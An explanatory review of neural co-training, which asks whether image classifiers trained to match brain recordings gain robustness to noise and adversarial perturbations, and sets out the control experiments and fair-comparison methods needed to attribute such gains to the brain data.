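# Does brain data itself make neural networks robust? Control experiments for networks trained to match neural recordings

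## What it means for brain data to make a network robust

Neural co-training trains an artificial neural network both to perform its own task, usually naming the object in a photograph, and to match responses recorded from the brain of an animal or a person looking at images. The "neural" in "neural co-training" refers to living neurons. Since 2019 several groups have reported that image classifiers trained this way handle damaged images, or deliberate attempts to fool them, better than the same classifiers trained on the task alone. The recordings came from the visual cortex of mice and macaques and from human brain scans.

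Training a network to match brain responses adds a second target, which can change the network in ways that have nothing to do with brains. Any gain in robustness may therefore not come from the brain data itself. This matters in practice because neural recordings are difficult and expensive to obtain, while a target computed from the images themselves costs almost nothing.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

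Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that they could make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly by changing the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The difference δ between the altered image and the original is an adversarial perturbation. Under the usual definition, which *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states formally, the label must change while the size of δ stays within some limit ε. This definition makes sense only for images that the network originally classified correctly.

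A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ by reducing thousands of pixel changes to one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²), which is the straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per pixel value.

A figure for perturbation size means little without the norm and the pixel scale. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. If every value shifts up or down by 3, the change has an L∞ size of 3 and an L2 size of 3 × √150,528, or about 1,164. Most papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, which divides both sizes by 255 and gives 0.012 and roughly 4.6. (*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) relies on this conversion to pair an L∞ limit of 3/255 with an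 L2 limit of 5.) If only one value changes instead, from 0 to 255, both sizes are 255 on the original scale. This second change is 85 times larger than the first by L∞, but less than a quarter of the size by L2.

Studies report robustness in two ways. Some fix the size of the attack and count how many images the network still labels correctly, as the public leaderboard RobustBench does. Its standard limits, listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), are 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 4/255 in L∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Other studies search for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label and report the median over many images, so a higher number means a more robust network. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), the first well-known neural co-training study, used the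 second method.

The strongest defences on the leaderboard use adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples produced during training, and they use no brain data. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey labels 75.28% of images correctly under the L∞ attack and 93.6% without it. Li and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarially trained network withstood L∞ perturbations more than eight times larger than their own network did. Neural co-training is interesting more for the claim about brains than for its scores.

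### Noise and common corruptions

Adversarial perturbations affect classifiers very differently from random noise, though the two are easy to confuse. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to 0% using perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

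*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of the gap. A linear unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn, which can be large for an image with many thousands of pixels even when ε is small. Random changes mostly cancel, and their expected effect on the sum is zero.

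The same paper includes an early control experiment comparing random noise with adversarial training. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Adding random noise of plus or minus ε to each pixel during training lowered that rate only to 86.2%, while adversarial training lowered it to 17.9%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined 15 types of common corruption in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression), each at five levels of severity. These corruptions are not tailored to a particular network. Corruption tests measure a network's average performance on images damaged in these ways, while adversarial tests measure its performance under the worst perturbation within a size limit. The most demanding adversarial tests are white-box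 attacks, which use the network's gradients to find the most harmful direction in which to change the image.

"Brain data made the network more robust" can mean at least three things, and co-training studies have measured different ones. Li and colleagues tested random noise and adversarial attacks. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, 2021) and Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (*Monkey upload*, 2026) tested common corruptions. A control that accounts for a gain on blurred images may be of very little use in explaining a gain under attack.

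### Where the recordings come from

Object recognition in primates depends on a chain of cortical areas called the ventral stream. Neurons in the first area, primary visual cortex (V1), respond to local edges at particular orientations. Further along, neurons in V4 are tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary, and neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT) combine information from larger parts of the image to respond selectively to complex shapes (*Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*). Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025), in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*, place IT at the top of the stream and note that its responses to a repeated image are generally stable. V1 responses change when the image or the eye moves slightly, which is one reason Jain and colleagues expected more from the later areas.

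Nearly all the data come from three recording methods. One of them, two-photon imaging, uses a laser microscope to watch neurons that carry a fluorescent calcium indicator, which brightens when a neuron is active. It can record many cells at once, and Li and colleagues used it to record about 8,000 units in mouse V1. They chose mice because the genetic tools exist for recording on that scale, though they acknowledged that mouse vision is less sophisticated than primate vision. However, calcium tracks a neuron's electrical spikes indirectly and slowly, and most studies sample it at 30 frames per second or fewer.

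Implanted electrodes record spikes directly, at 20,000 samples per second or more, but usually from far fewer cells. Safarani and colleagues recorded 458 neurons in the V1 of two macaques over 32 sessions with a 32-channel probe. Jain and colleagues used IT data covering 168 recording sites and 3,200 images. Larger datasets now exist. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* uses recordings from 15 electrode arrays in the V1, V4 and IT of two macaques that viewed more than 20,000 photographs.

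Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, so it is the usual choice for human subjects. It tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, but fMRI covers the whole ventral stream. For example, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) followed responses to noisy photographs from V1 to ventral temporal cortex in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*.

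Brain data depends partly on the instrument used to record it. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, compared two-photon calcium imaging with electrode recordings from mice that had viewed the same stimuli under closely matched conditions. Electrodes showed a larger share of neurons responding, while imaging showed more selective neurons. Much of the difference came from the methods, because electrode recordings tend to miss quiet neurons and calcium indicators exaggerate bursts of spikes. The "statistics of brain responses" that are said to benefit a network therefore partly reflect the recording method.

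### From a gain to a claim about brains

Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019) gave the reasoning behind neural co-training in *Engineering a less artificial intelligence*. Many solutions fit the same training images, and a network's inductive bias, the preference built into its architecture and learning rule, determines which one it learns. Brains generalize to new conditions far better than networks do, so presumably they have the better bias. If a network has to match brain responses while it learns its task, it might acquire some of that bias.

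Even if the co-trained network is more robust than an untreated one, the brain's robustness may not have passed into it through the recordings, because the two networks differ in more than the presence of brain data. The co-trained network also had an additional loss (a quantity that training tries to reduce) acting on its internal layers, and it usually processed additional images.

A constraint that uses no brain data can make a network considerably more robust. Szegedy and colleagues varied weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, in a simple digit classifier. Between the weakest and the strongest setting, the average distortion needed to defeat the classifier more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.14, though the error rate on ordinary test digits also rose, from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues, however, wrote that dropout, pretraining and model averaging do not significantly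 reduce vulnerability. Both findings can be right, because they concern different methods and different networks. Researchers therefore can't assume that the benefit of a generic constraint is zero, or that it is large, without measuring it in the network they are studying.

Robustness by itself also does not show that a network has become more like a brain. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier predicted individual people's choices at chance level (48.6% to 51.3% of the time) on the images generated with it, while the majority vote of other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time. These images were a deliberately harsh test. Seventeen other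 robust classifiers, which were not used to generate the images, did better, agreeing with people 67.3% of the time, but this was still well below the 81.3% agreement between one person and another.

### Four explanations and their controls

There are at least four possible explanations for why a co-trained network is more robust than one without co-training. Each predicts a different result when researchers keep the training procedure but replace the neural data with another target.

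| Explanation | Where the gain comes from | Control that tests it | Result that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any extra loss helps | A second objective restrains the network, whatever its content | Match arbitrary random numbers under the same training procedure | The arbitrary target gives the same gain |
| The statistics of the responses help | Overall properties such as the spread of the responses or the correlations among neurons, regardless of which image evoked which response | Noise-matched control: random numbers that share chosen statistics with the recordings | Matched noise gives the same gain, and arbitrary numbers do not |
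| An image-dependent target helps, whatever its source | The target fits the images, for instance by recording which of them are alike | Shuffled control: real responses, reassigned to the wrong images. Then a synthetic target, computed without recordings | Shuffling removes the gain, and a synthetic target restores it |
| Information found only in brains helps | Something in the recordings that no other source supplies | A range of strong synthetic targets | Every one of them falls short of the neural target |

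The accounts can all be partly true. For example, an extra loss might produce a third of a gain in robustness, and the match between the brain data and the images might produce the rest. The size of each control's effect therefore matters as well as its presence.

Most co-training studies rely on the shuffled control, which keeps the recorded values and breaks only their link to the images. If the real pairing makes a network more robust than the shuffled one does, the statistics of the responses cannot fully explain the gain, which depends at least partly on a target that fits the images. The control is therefore good for separating the second explanation from the third.

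Shuffling the neural responses cannot show that brain data contains something unique. If a network were trained to match a light meter's reading for each photograph instead of a mouse's neural responses, shuffling the readings would also remove any benefit that depended on the match, but this would not show that light meters contain something unique. Any target that depends on the images fails in the same way when shuffled, whether it came from cortex, pixels or another network. Safarani and colleagues saw no benefit from shuffled responses and took this to suggest that their gain was "due to the original neural data". That is fair if it means the correctly paired data, but the result does not show that the data had to come from a monkey.

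Testing the fourth explanation requires rival targets that also fit the images. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, built one from pixel values alone and reported gains comparable to those from mouse recordings. One such success is enough to refute the claim that gains on the measure in question are specific to brain data. A rival target that fails is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues found that a target taken from one layer of a standard image network helped less than the mouse data did, but this rules out only that layer of that network. They acknowledged that it was "unclear which aspects of neural representation make it work".

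## Turning recordings into a training target

An image classifier usually has far more units than a recording has neurons, and the two do not correspond one to one. Researchers therefore have to decide what to extract from the recordings and how to measure its mismatch with a layer of the network. These decisions determine how much of the brain's response the network has to reproduce, and they can also add things to the target that did not come from a brain. The target that Li and colleagues built from mouse V1 in 2019 is worth following step by step, because most later work copies it or reacts to it.

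### From responses to similarities

Li and colleagues showed mice grayscale photographs for half a second each. The mice's heads were fixed, but they could run on a treadmill. They saw 5,000 of the 5,100 images once and the other 100 ten times, for a total of 6,000 presentations. This schedule covered many images but made the measured response to most of them less precise, because a neuron's response to the same photograph varies a lot between showings and most images had no repeats to average.

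The 100 repeated images made it possible to estimate how reliable each neuron was. For a neuron a, the signal strength σₐ is the standard deviation, across images, of its average response to each image. The noise strength ηₐ is the square root of the variance across repeats of the same image, averaged over images. Li and colleagues multiplied every response of the neuron by wₐ = σₐ/ηₐ, so an unreliable neuron counts for little even if it is very active.

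The weighted responses of all the neurons to image i form a vector rᵢ. Li and colleagues subtracted the average vector r̄ over all images and divided the result by its length to get the unit vector eᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/‖rᵢ − r̄‖. The similarity of two images is the dot product Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ, a cosine similarity. It runs from −1, when the two responses depart from the average in opposite directions, to 1, when they depart in the same direction.

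A made-up example with three images and two neurons shows the arithmetic. Neuron A has a weight of 1, and neuron B, which is noisier, has a weight of 0.5.

| Image | Raw responses (A, B) | Weighted | Centred | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 12 | 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 0.447, 0.894 |
| 2 | 6, 10 | 6, 5 | 2, 1 | 0.894, 0.447 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | −0.707, −0.707 |

The similarity of images 1 and 2 is 0.447 × 0.894 + 0.894 × 0.447 = 0.80. Doing the same for the other pairs gives the whole similarity matrix:

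| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.95 |
| Image 2 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.95 |
| Image 3 | −0.95 | −0.95 | 1 |

Both preliminary steps affect the result. Without the weighting, images 1 and 2 would have a similarity of 0.86, because the noisier neuron happens to have the larger responses. Without the centring, images 1 and 3 would have a similarity of 0.996 instead of −0.95, because firing rates are never negative and so uncentred responses all point in roughly the same direction.

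Swapping neurons A and B would not change the matrix, and neither would rotating all the response vectors together. A network can therefore match the matrix without containing any unit that behaves like a mouse neuron, as long as it arranges the images in the same way relative to one another.

### The denoising model

Similarities computed from single presentations are poor estimates. Noise lengthens the response vectors without aligning them, so it makes the similarities more variable and pulls them towards zero. If noise contributes as much to a vector's squared length as the signal does, a true similarity of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.4 on average.

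For the 100 repeated images, Li and colleagues averaged the similarities over many pairs of presentations to get a reference. Single-presentation similarities correlated with this reference at only r = 0.39. The reference was consistent across scans of different neurons, days and animals, with similarities varying much less between scans than between repeats of the same image.

For the images shown once, they trained a denoising model to predict the neurons' responses from the image and the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed. The model is a small convolutional network, which applies the same local filters across the whole image. It has three layers followed by a linear readout for each neuron. The behavioural inputs allow the model to separate changes caused by eye and body movements from changes caused by the image. Its predictions contain no trial-to-trial noise.

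Li and colleagues then built the similarity matrix from the predicted responses as before, but also multiplied each neuron's weight by vₐ, the correlation between its predicted and recorded responses, so that poorly predicted neurons counted for less. On the repeated images, which they kept for evaluation and for setting the weights, the model's similarities correlated with the reference at r = 0.73, explaining 53% of the variance, compared with 15% for single presentations. The final target was the matrix for the other 5,000 images, averaged over eight scans, with about 12.5 million different image pairs.

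### Adding the target to training

The full loss is L = L_task + αL_similarity, where α is the regularization strength. For each pair of images, the similarity loss is

L_similarity = [arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of the network) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of the neural target)]².

The function arctanh stretches the range from −1 to 1 over the whole number line, so a given error adds more to the loss near the ends of that range. If the target is 0.8 and the network's similarity is 0.5, the loss is 0.30. If the target is 0.3 and the network's similarity is 0, the error is also 0.3, but the loss is only 0.096. Arctanh is infinite at exactly 1 and −1, so Attias and colleagues, whose pixel-based targets include both values, had to shift those targets slightly toward 0.

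The network was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, and its task was to name the objects in grayscale CIFAR-10 images. In each training step, it first processed a batch of CIFAR-10 images for the task loss, then a batch of image pairs from the mouse experiment for the similarity loss. The second batch roughly doubled the training time. The mouse images needed no labels because the similarity loss used only their similarities.

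Nobody knows in advance which layer of a network should correspond to mouse V1, so Li and colleagues computed similarities at five layers (1, 5, 9, 13 and 17) and combined them using weights learned during training. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so training can shift the constraint between layers but cannot remove it.

Nearly all the weight usually ended up on one layer, but not always the same one. At α = 16, it ended up on layer 5 in two of three training runs and on layer 9 in the other. At α = 32, the average weight was split evenly between layers 1 and 5. The choice of target may also affect which layer gets the weight. With pixel-based targets in the same setting, Attias and colleagues found average weights of 0.62 on layer 1 and 0.38 on layer 5. Two networks trained with different targets may therefore also differ in where the constraint acts, which makes them harder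 to compare.

### Other ways to match

**Linear readout.** A more direct method trains the network to predict the firing rates themselves. Safarani and colleagues attached a readout to an intermediate layer of VGG-19, another standard classifier. The readout predicted each macaque neuron's spike count from that layer's output, and the loss was the squared error of the predictions. The layer has to contain the information needed to reproduce every neuron's response, in a form that a simple readout can extract. But the readout can rescale the layer's units, mix them, or ignore some.

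Li and colleagues argued that similarity matching is "a tighter constraint" for this reason. Suppose a layer has two units whose centred outputs match the example above exactly: (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−3, −3). If the first unit's output becomes ten times larger, the readout can divide it by ten and make the same predictions, so its loss does not change. But the similarity of images 1 and 2 rises from 0.80 to 0.99, which similarity matching would penalize.

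Some of the same researchers were later more favourable to readouts. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that a shallow readout can do little computation of its own, so the network underneath still has to encode neural features. The two arguments are compatible, because a readout ensures that the neural features are present but does not stop the layer from also carrying fragile features that the classifier uses.

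Safarani and colleagues also learn the balance between the two tasks during training. In their loss, the squared prediction error is divided by 2σₙ², where σₙ is a learned noise level, and a log σₙ term stops σₙ from growing without limit. For a fixed error, the sum of these two terms is lowest when σₙ² equals that error. A target the network predicts badly therefore gets a smaller weight, so a meaningless control target may constrain the network less than the real one does.

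**Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA).** Matching the recordings tightly can be a disadvantage. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) objected that similarity matching forces a whole layer to resemble the few neurons that were recorded. Each session in their data covered about 100 neurons, which responded to only part of the visual field. They added that cosine similarity cannot capture strongly nonlinear relationships and lets noisy neurons obscure reliable ones. The noise objection applies to unweighted similarities, and much less to the mouse target, which uses signal-to-noise weights.

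Their alternative builds on canonical correlation analysis. It finds a weighted sum of the network's features and a weighted sum of the brain responses that correlate as strongly as possible across images. It then finds further pairs of sums that are independent of the earlier ones. The deep version first passes each side through its own small network. Pirlot and colleagues reduced both sides to ten outputs and trained the whole system to maximize the ten correlations. The classifier has to share up to ten dimensions of variation with the recordings, but almost everything else is unconstrained, including how the system transforms the brain data.

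This much freedom makes it easier to get a low loss by chance. Pirlot and colleagues computed the correlations on batches of 50 images. With ten outputs on each side, unrelated random numbers produce canonical correlations of roughly 0.45 (root mean square) on a batch of that size, before any training. A high DCCA score on a batch is therefore weak evidence that the network has copied anything specific about the images.

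**Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) matched a network to macaque IT with a loss that used CKA. Like the mouse target, CKA compares two tables of similarities between images, but it uses dot products instead of cosines and reduces the comparison to one score. If K and L are the two tables after centring, linear CKA is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²). A score of 1 means that K and L are proportional.

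The network has to copy the overall geometry of the responses, including which images evoke unusually strong responses. CKA ignores rotations and changes in overall scale, but stretching the responses along a single direction changes the score, so CKA constrains a layer more tightly than a linear readout. Li and colleagues noted that their loss is close to CKA when the similarities are not near 1 or −1.

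The standard CKA score has a bias that matters here. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that it can be high for unrelated data when there are many more features than images. For random numbers with N images and P₁ and P₂ features, an approximation they give can be written as

CKA ≈ 1/√[(1 + (N + 1)/P₁)(1 + (N + 1)/P₂)].

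With 100 images, 168 recording sites and a network layer of 10,000 units, the expected score is about 0.79 even when the recordings and the layer's activity are unrelated. Murphy and colleagues also found that shuffling real brain responses across images hardly changed the standard score, while a debiased version detected similarity only when the pairing was correct. They noted that earlier studies that trained networks with CKA, including the one by Dapello and colleagues, did not specify the debiased version. With the standard score, a network might reduce its loss partly by spreading its activity over more dimensions, without learning which images evoke similar brain responses.

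Even after debiasing for the number of images, CKA estimates are biased when the recording covers only a subset of the neurons, which is always the case in cortex. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Limited Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) showed this and proposed an estimator that corrects for both biases.

Jain and colleagues tried **InfoNCE** and **VICReg**, two losses from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from unlabelled data by comparing two versions of the same item. Here the two versions are the network's representation of an image and the monkey's response to it. As in DCCA, a separate small network converts each version into ten numbers.

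InfoNCE is low when the network's output for an image is closer to the brain's output for the same image than to the outputs for other images in the batch, so the network must tell the images apart in a way that agrees with the brain data. However, it treats every other image as equally wrong and does not specify whether image 1 should be closer to image 2 or to image 3. The brain responses could therefore serve largely as labels that identify each image, and almost any set of distinct labels might work.

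The VICReg loss has three terms. The distance term is the squared distance between the network's output and the brain's output for the same image. The variance term keeps each output number varying across images, since otherwise both outputs could shrink to a constant and match perfectly. The covariance term penalizes duplication among these numbers. The variance and covariance terms apply to the network and the brain separately, so they would push the network towards varied, non-redundant features whatever the recordings contained. Some of VICReg's effect could therefore be generic regularization built into the loss.

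How much freedom a matching method should allow is partly an empirical question. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a sensible standard, which is to allow the kinds of transformation needed to map one animal's responses onto another's, and to apply them in both directions. The proposal is about comparing models with brains, but it also shows a weakness in using a readout as a training loss. A readout maps only from network to brain, so it does not detect features that the network has and the brain lacks. A mapping from brain to network would reveal those features because it would fail to predict them.

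### What the denoising model contributes

Li and colleagues also trained networks on similarities computed directly from the recordings. These networks did not show the same boost in accuracy on noisy images as networks trained on the denoised target. Li and colleagues tested the raw target only with Gaussian noise, not with adversarial attacks. They attributed the difference to the variability of the neural responses, which is plausible given the correlation of 0.39. The narrower range of the raw similarities may also have contributed, since a target close to zero for most pairs trains the network toward a different geometry than a target with pronounced clusters.

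Safarani and colleagues found a smaller difference in macaques. They measured each network's accuracy on corrupted images as a percentage of a baseline network's accuracy. Training on the recorded responses gave 109%, and training on a denoising model's predictions gave 118%. The raw recordings were therefore useful without denoising, at least for common corruptions and with a readout loss.

The extra nine points can't be attributed to removing noise alone, because the denoising model also provided responses to more images. The recordings covered about 24,000 images, but Safarani and colleagues used the model to predict responses to all 100,000 training images of their classification task, including ones the monkeys never saw. The network then learned both tasks from the same images, and they thought this was one reason for the improvement. Jain and colleagues, who matched recorded responses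 directly, suggested using a similar model to enlarge their dataset.

Denoising makes it harder to establish where a gain in robustness comes from, because a target made from predicted responses partly reflects the biases of the artificial network that predicted them. The mouse model was shallow, convolutional and heavily regularized. Li and colleagues considered the regularization an advantage because it favours reliable visual features, but it may also favour simple features that were not especially prominent in the mouse responses. The weight vₐ adds to this effect by giving more influence to neurons that this kind of model predicts well. The resulting matrix correlates strongly with one computed from pixels (r = 0.83, according to Attias and colleagues), and it is hard to say how much of that correlation comes from the cortex and how much from the model.

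Safarani and colleagues showed that a robust artificial network can pass on its robustness through predicted neural responses. They first trained a network on images with the same types of corruption they would later test. They then froze it, fitted a readout from one of its layers to the macaque recordings, and used this model to predict neural responses to clean images. A new network trained to classify clean images and match these predictions came close to the first network's robustness on most corruptions, although it had never seen a corrupted image. They intended this as a realistic upper limit for co-training. The result also means that fitting a model to real neurons does not guarantee that the useful part of its predictions came from those neurons.

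The denoising model therefore needs its own controls, and the simplest is to leave it untrained. A convolutional network with random weights still tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so its similarity matrix reflects similarities between the images without using any recordings. If training a classifier to match this matrix made it as robust as the mouse target did, the denoising model's architecture would be enough to explain the gain.

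Li and colleagues came close to this idea when they suggested viewing their shuffled matrix as the output of a poorly trained predictive model. The analogy is misleading because an untrained model's matrix is still related to the images, while a shuffled matrix is not. Untrained networks can match brain data surprisingly well. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones, so the untrained networks reached about 64% of the trained networks' level.

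Other versions of the control change one component at a time. Researchers can keep the random filters and fit only the readout to the recordings, train the same architecture to recognize objects instead of predicting neurons, or fit a very different architecture to the same recordings. If the gain in robustness changes with the architecture while the recordings stay the same, part of the gain comes from the denoising model. If the gain holds across architectures but disappears when the models are untrained, the recordings contribute something that the architectures do not. Each replacement matrix should have the same spread of similarity values as the original, because the spread affects how strongly the matching loss influences the classifier.

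## Setting up a fair comparison between networks

A control target is informative only if the network trained on it differs from the co-trained network only in the target. The two may also differ in the images they process, the number of training steps, how much they were tuned, and how strongly the extra loss constrains them. Images and steps are easy to equalize, but strength is much harder because every definition of equal strength favors some targets over others.

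### Images, steps and tuning effort

The baseline, trained on the task alone, usually gets the least training. Jain and colleagues trained every network for 500 epochs (passes through the task images), but an epoch took about 14 seconds for the baseline and 77 seconds for a network matching three brain areas. A stricter baseline would also process the extra photographs shown to the co-trained network, but with the matching loss multiplied by zero. This matters most in networks with batch normalization, which rescale their activity using averages over the images they process, so the extra photographs can change them even without a matching loss. Control networks should see the same photographs as the co-trained network, in the same order, and receive the same number of weight updates.

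Unequal tuning is easier to overlook. Suppose five settings of a method are equally good, and their measured robustness varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of the five will look about 1.2 points better than it is, while the score of a control tried at a single setting won't be inflated in this way. Researchers can avoid this by trying the same number of settings for every target, choosing among them on validation images, and then retraining networks at the chosen setting with new seeds (the random numbers that fix a network's initial weights and the order of its training images).

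### Three ways to equalize strength

Researchers can give every target the same weight α, choose each target's α so that all networks have the same accuracy on clean images, or choose the α that gives each target its best robustness. Invented results for five values of α illustrate how much this choice matters. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on noisy images, in percent.

| α | Neural target | Control target |
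|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92, 30 | 92, 30 |
| 5 | 92, 32 | 90, 40 |
| 10 | 91, 36 | 86, 46 |
| 20 | 90, 44 | 78, 43 |
| 40 | 88, 52 | 65, 35 |

At the same weight, α = 10, the control target gives 10 points higher accuracy on noisy images than the neural target. When the networks are matched at 90% clean accuracy, the neural target gives 4 points higher accuracy on noisy images. The neural target is also ahead by 6 points when each target is used at its best weight, but the control would have been ahead by 2 if the sweep had stopped at α = 20.

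The same weight α can constrain a network more or less strongly depending on the target's values. With Li and colleagues' arctanh loss, when the network's own similarity is 0, a target of 0.99 produces a gradient nearly five times as large as a target of 0.5. Equal weights therefore tend to give more influence to targets with extreme values. When Li and colleagues varied α from 0 to 32, robustness to noise rose steadily, but at α = 2 the network was almost indistinguishable from the baseline. A control could therefore seem not to improve robustness only because it constrains the network too weakly.

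**Matching on clean accuracy** ensures that each constraint lowers accuracy by the same amount, which is often what a practitioner cares about. It favours targets that are compatible with the task. A target that groups images much as the classifier needs to will lower accuracy only slightly, so its α can go very high, while a meaningless target causes the same loss at a low α. If the neural target raises clean accuracy, the control may not match it at any setting. Matching is also imprecise where accuracy barely changes with α, as with the neural target between α = 0 and α = 5 in the table.

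Tuning each target separately is the fairest way to compare the best each can achieve, but it favours targets with more settings to adjust or a better-chosen range of values. The thresholded pixel target that Attias and colleagues used has two settings, α and a similarity threshold, while the mouse target has only α. The most robust setting may also give unacceptably low clean accuracy.

The best solution is to plot robustness against clean accuracy for the whole sweep, with one curve per target. If the neural curve lies above the control's at every clean accuracy they share, the neural target offers a better trade-off over that range, and researchers don't have to justify choosing a particular α. If the curves cross, the better target depends on how much accuracy the user will give up. Bunzel also argues against combining the two measures into one score. Across 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks,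 he found that clean accuracy averaged 7.59 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

Attias and colleagues made a plot of this kind, dividing both accuracies by the baseline's. They accepted settings that kept at least 90% of the baseline's clean accuracy and exceeded its accuracy on distorted images. Such a minimum is a sensible way to pick one setting for a headline result, if researchers fix it before they see the results.

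### Ordinary regularizers as further comparisons

A control target shows whether the content of the neural target matters. A good study also includes sweeps of weight decay, dropout, noise augmentation and a penalty on input gradients, to test whether an established method would have made the network as robust with fewer resources.

Most baselines already use weight decay, so the comparison needs stronger weight decay than usual. At ordinary settings, it seems to do little against attacks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used weight decay to train a Swin Transformer, an image classifier. Without a specific defence, the network labelled 84.19% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly but none under an L∞ attack of 1/255.

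Dropout switches off random units during training. Recent evidence on whether it protects against adversarial attacks is limited and comes from outside vision. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) compared network traffic classifiers with and without 50% dropout and found only marginal differences in how often attacks succeeded, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. This agrees with what Goodfellow and colleagues wrote about images in 2014.

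Noise augmentation, which adds random noise to training images, is a much stronger competitor on noisy test images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), adding Gaussian noise to as little as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data substantially reduced the loss on noisy test images, though heavy noise worsened results on clean ones. But the comparison is unfair if the robustness test also uses Gaussian noise, because the network was trained on that distortion. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) notes that training on one distortion generally does not protect a network against distortions it has not seen. The comparison should therefore also cover blur, weather and adversarial attacks.

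Researchers can also combine noise augmentation with co-training. If the combination is no better than noise augmentation alone, the two methods probably work in overlapping ways. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) used this design for a different brain-inspired method, which injects correlated noise into a network's internal layers. Combining this noise injection with Gaussian augmentation protected networks better than either method alone, particularly against strong attacks.

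The input-gradient penalty is the most demanding comparison for adversarial robustness. The input gradient ∇ₓL describes how the task loss L changes with each pixel. To a first approximation, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The penalty adds a multiple of this bound to the training loss. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical analysis of two-layer networks that adversarial training with small perturbations is roughly equivalent to the same penalty plus weight decay.

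Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got 51.58% accuracy under a 4/255 attack on ImageNet with this gradient penalty, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training, using about 63% as much computation. The result depended on the network's activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. When trained with the penalty, a ResNet-50 with ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, lost much of its clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. The same network with GELU, a smooth function, did nearly as well as with adversarial training. Standard ResNets use ReLU, including the ResNet-18 common in co-training studies, so a poor result there would be weak evidence against the penalty. A fair test would use a smooth activation function in every network compared.

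*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports that a related penalty produced a smaller gain of 1.04 percentage points under a ten-step attack.

### Choosing the attack

Measured robustness is an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where the one used failed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It is quick but relies on the loss being nearly linear over the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and brings the image back within the size limit whenever the total change exceeds it.

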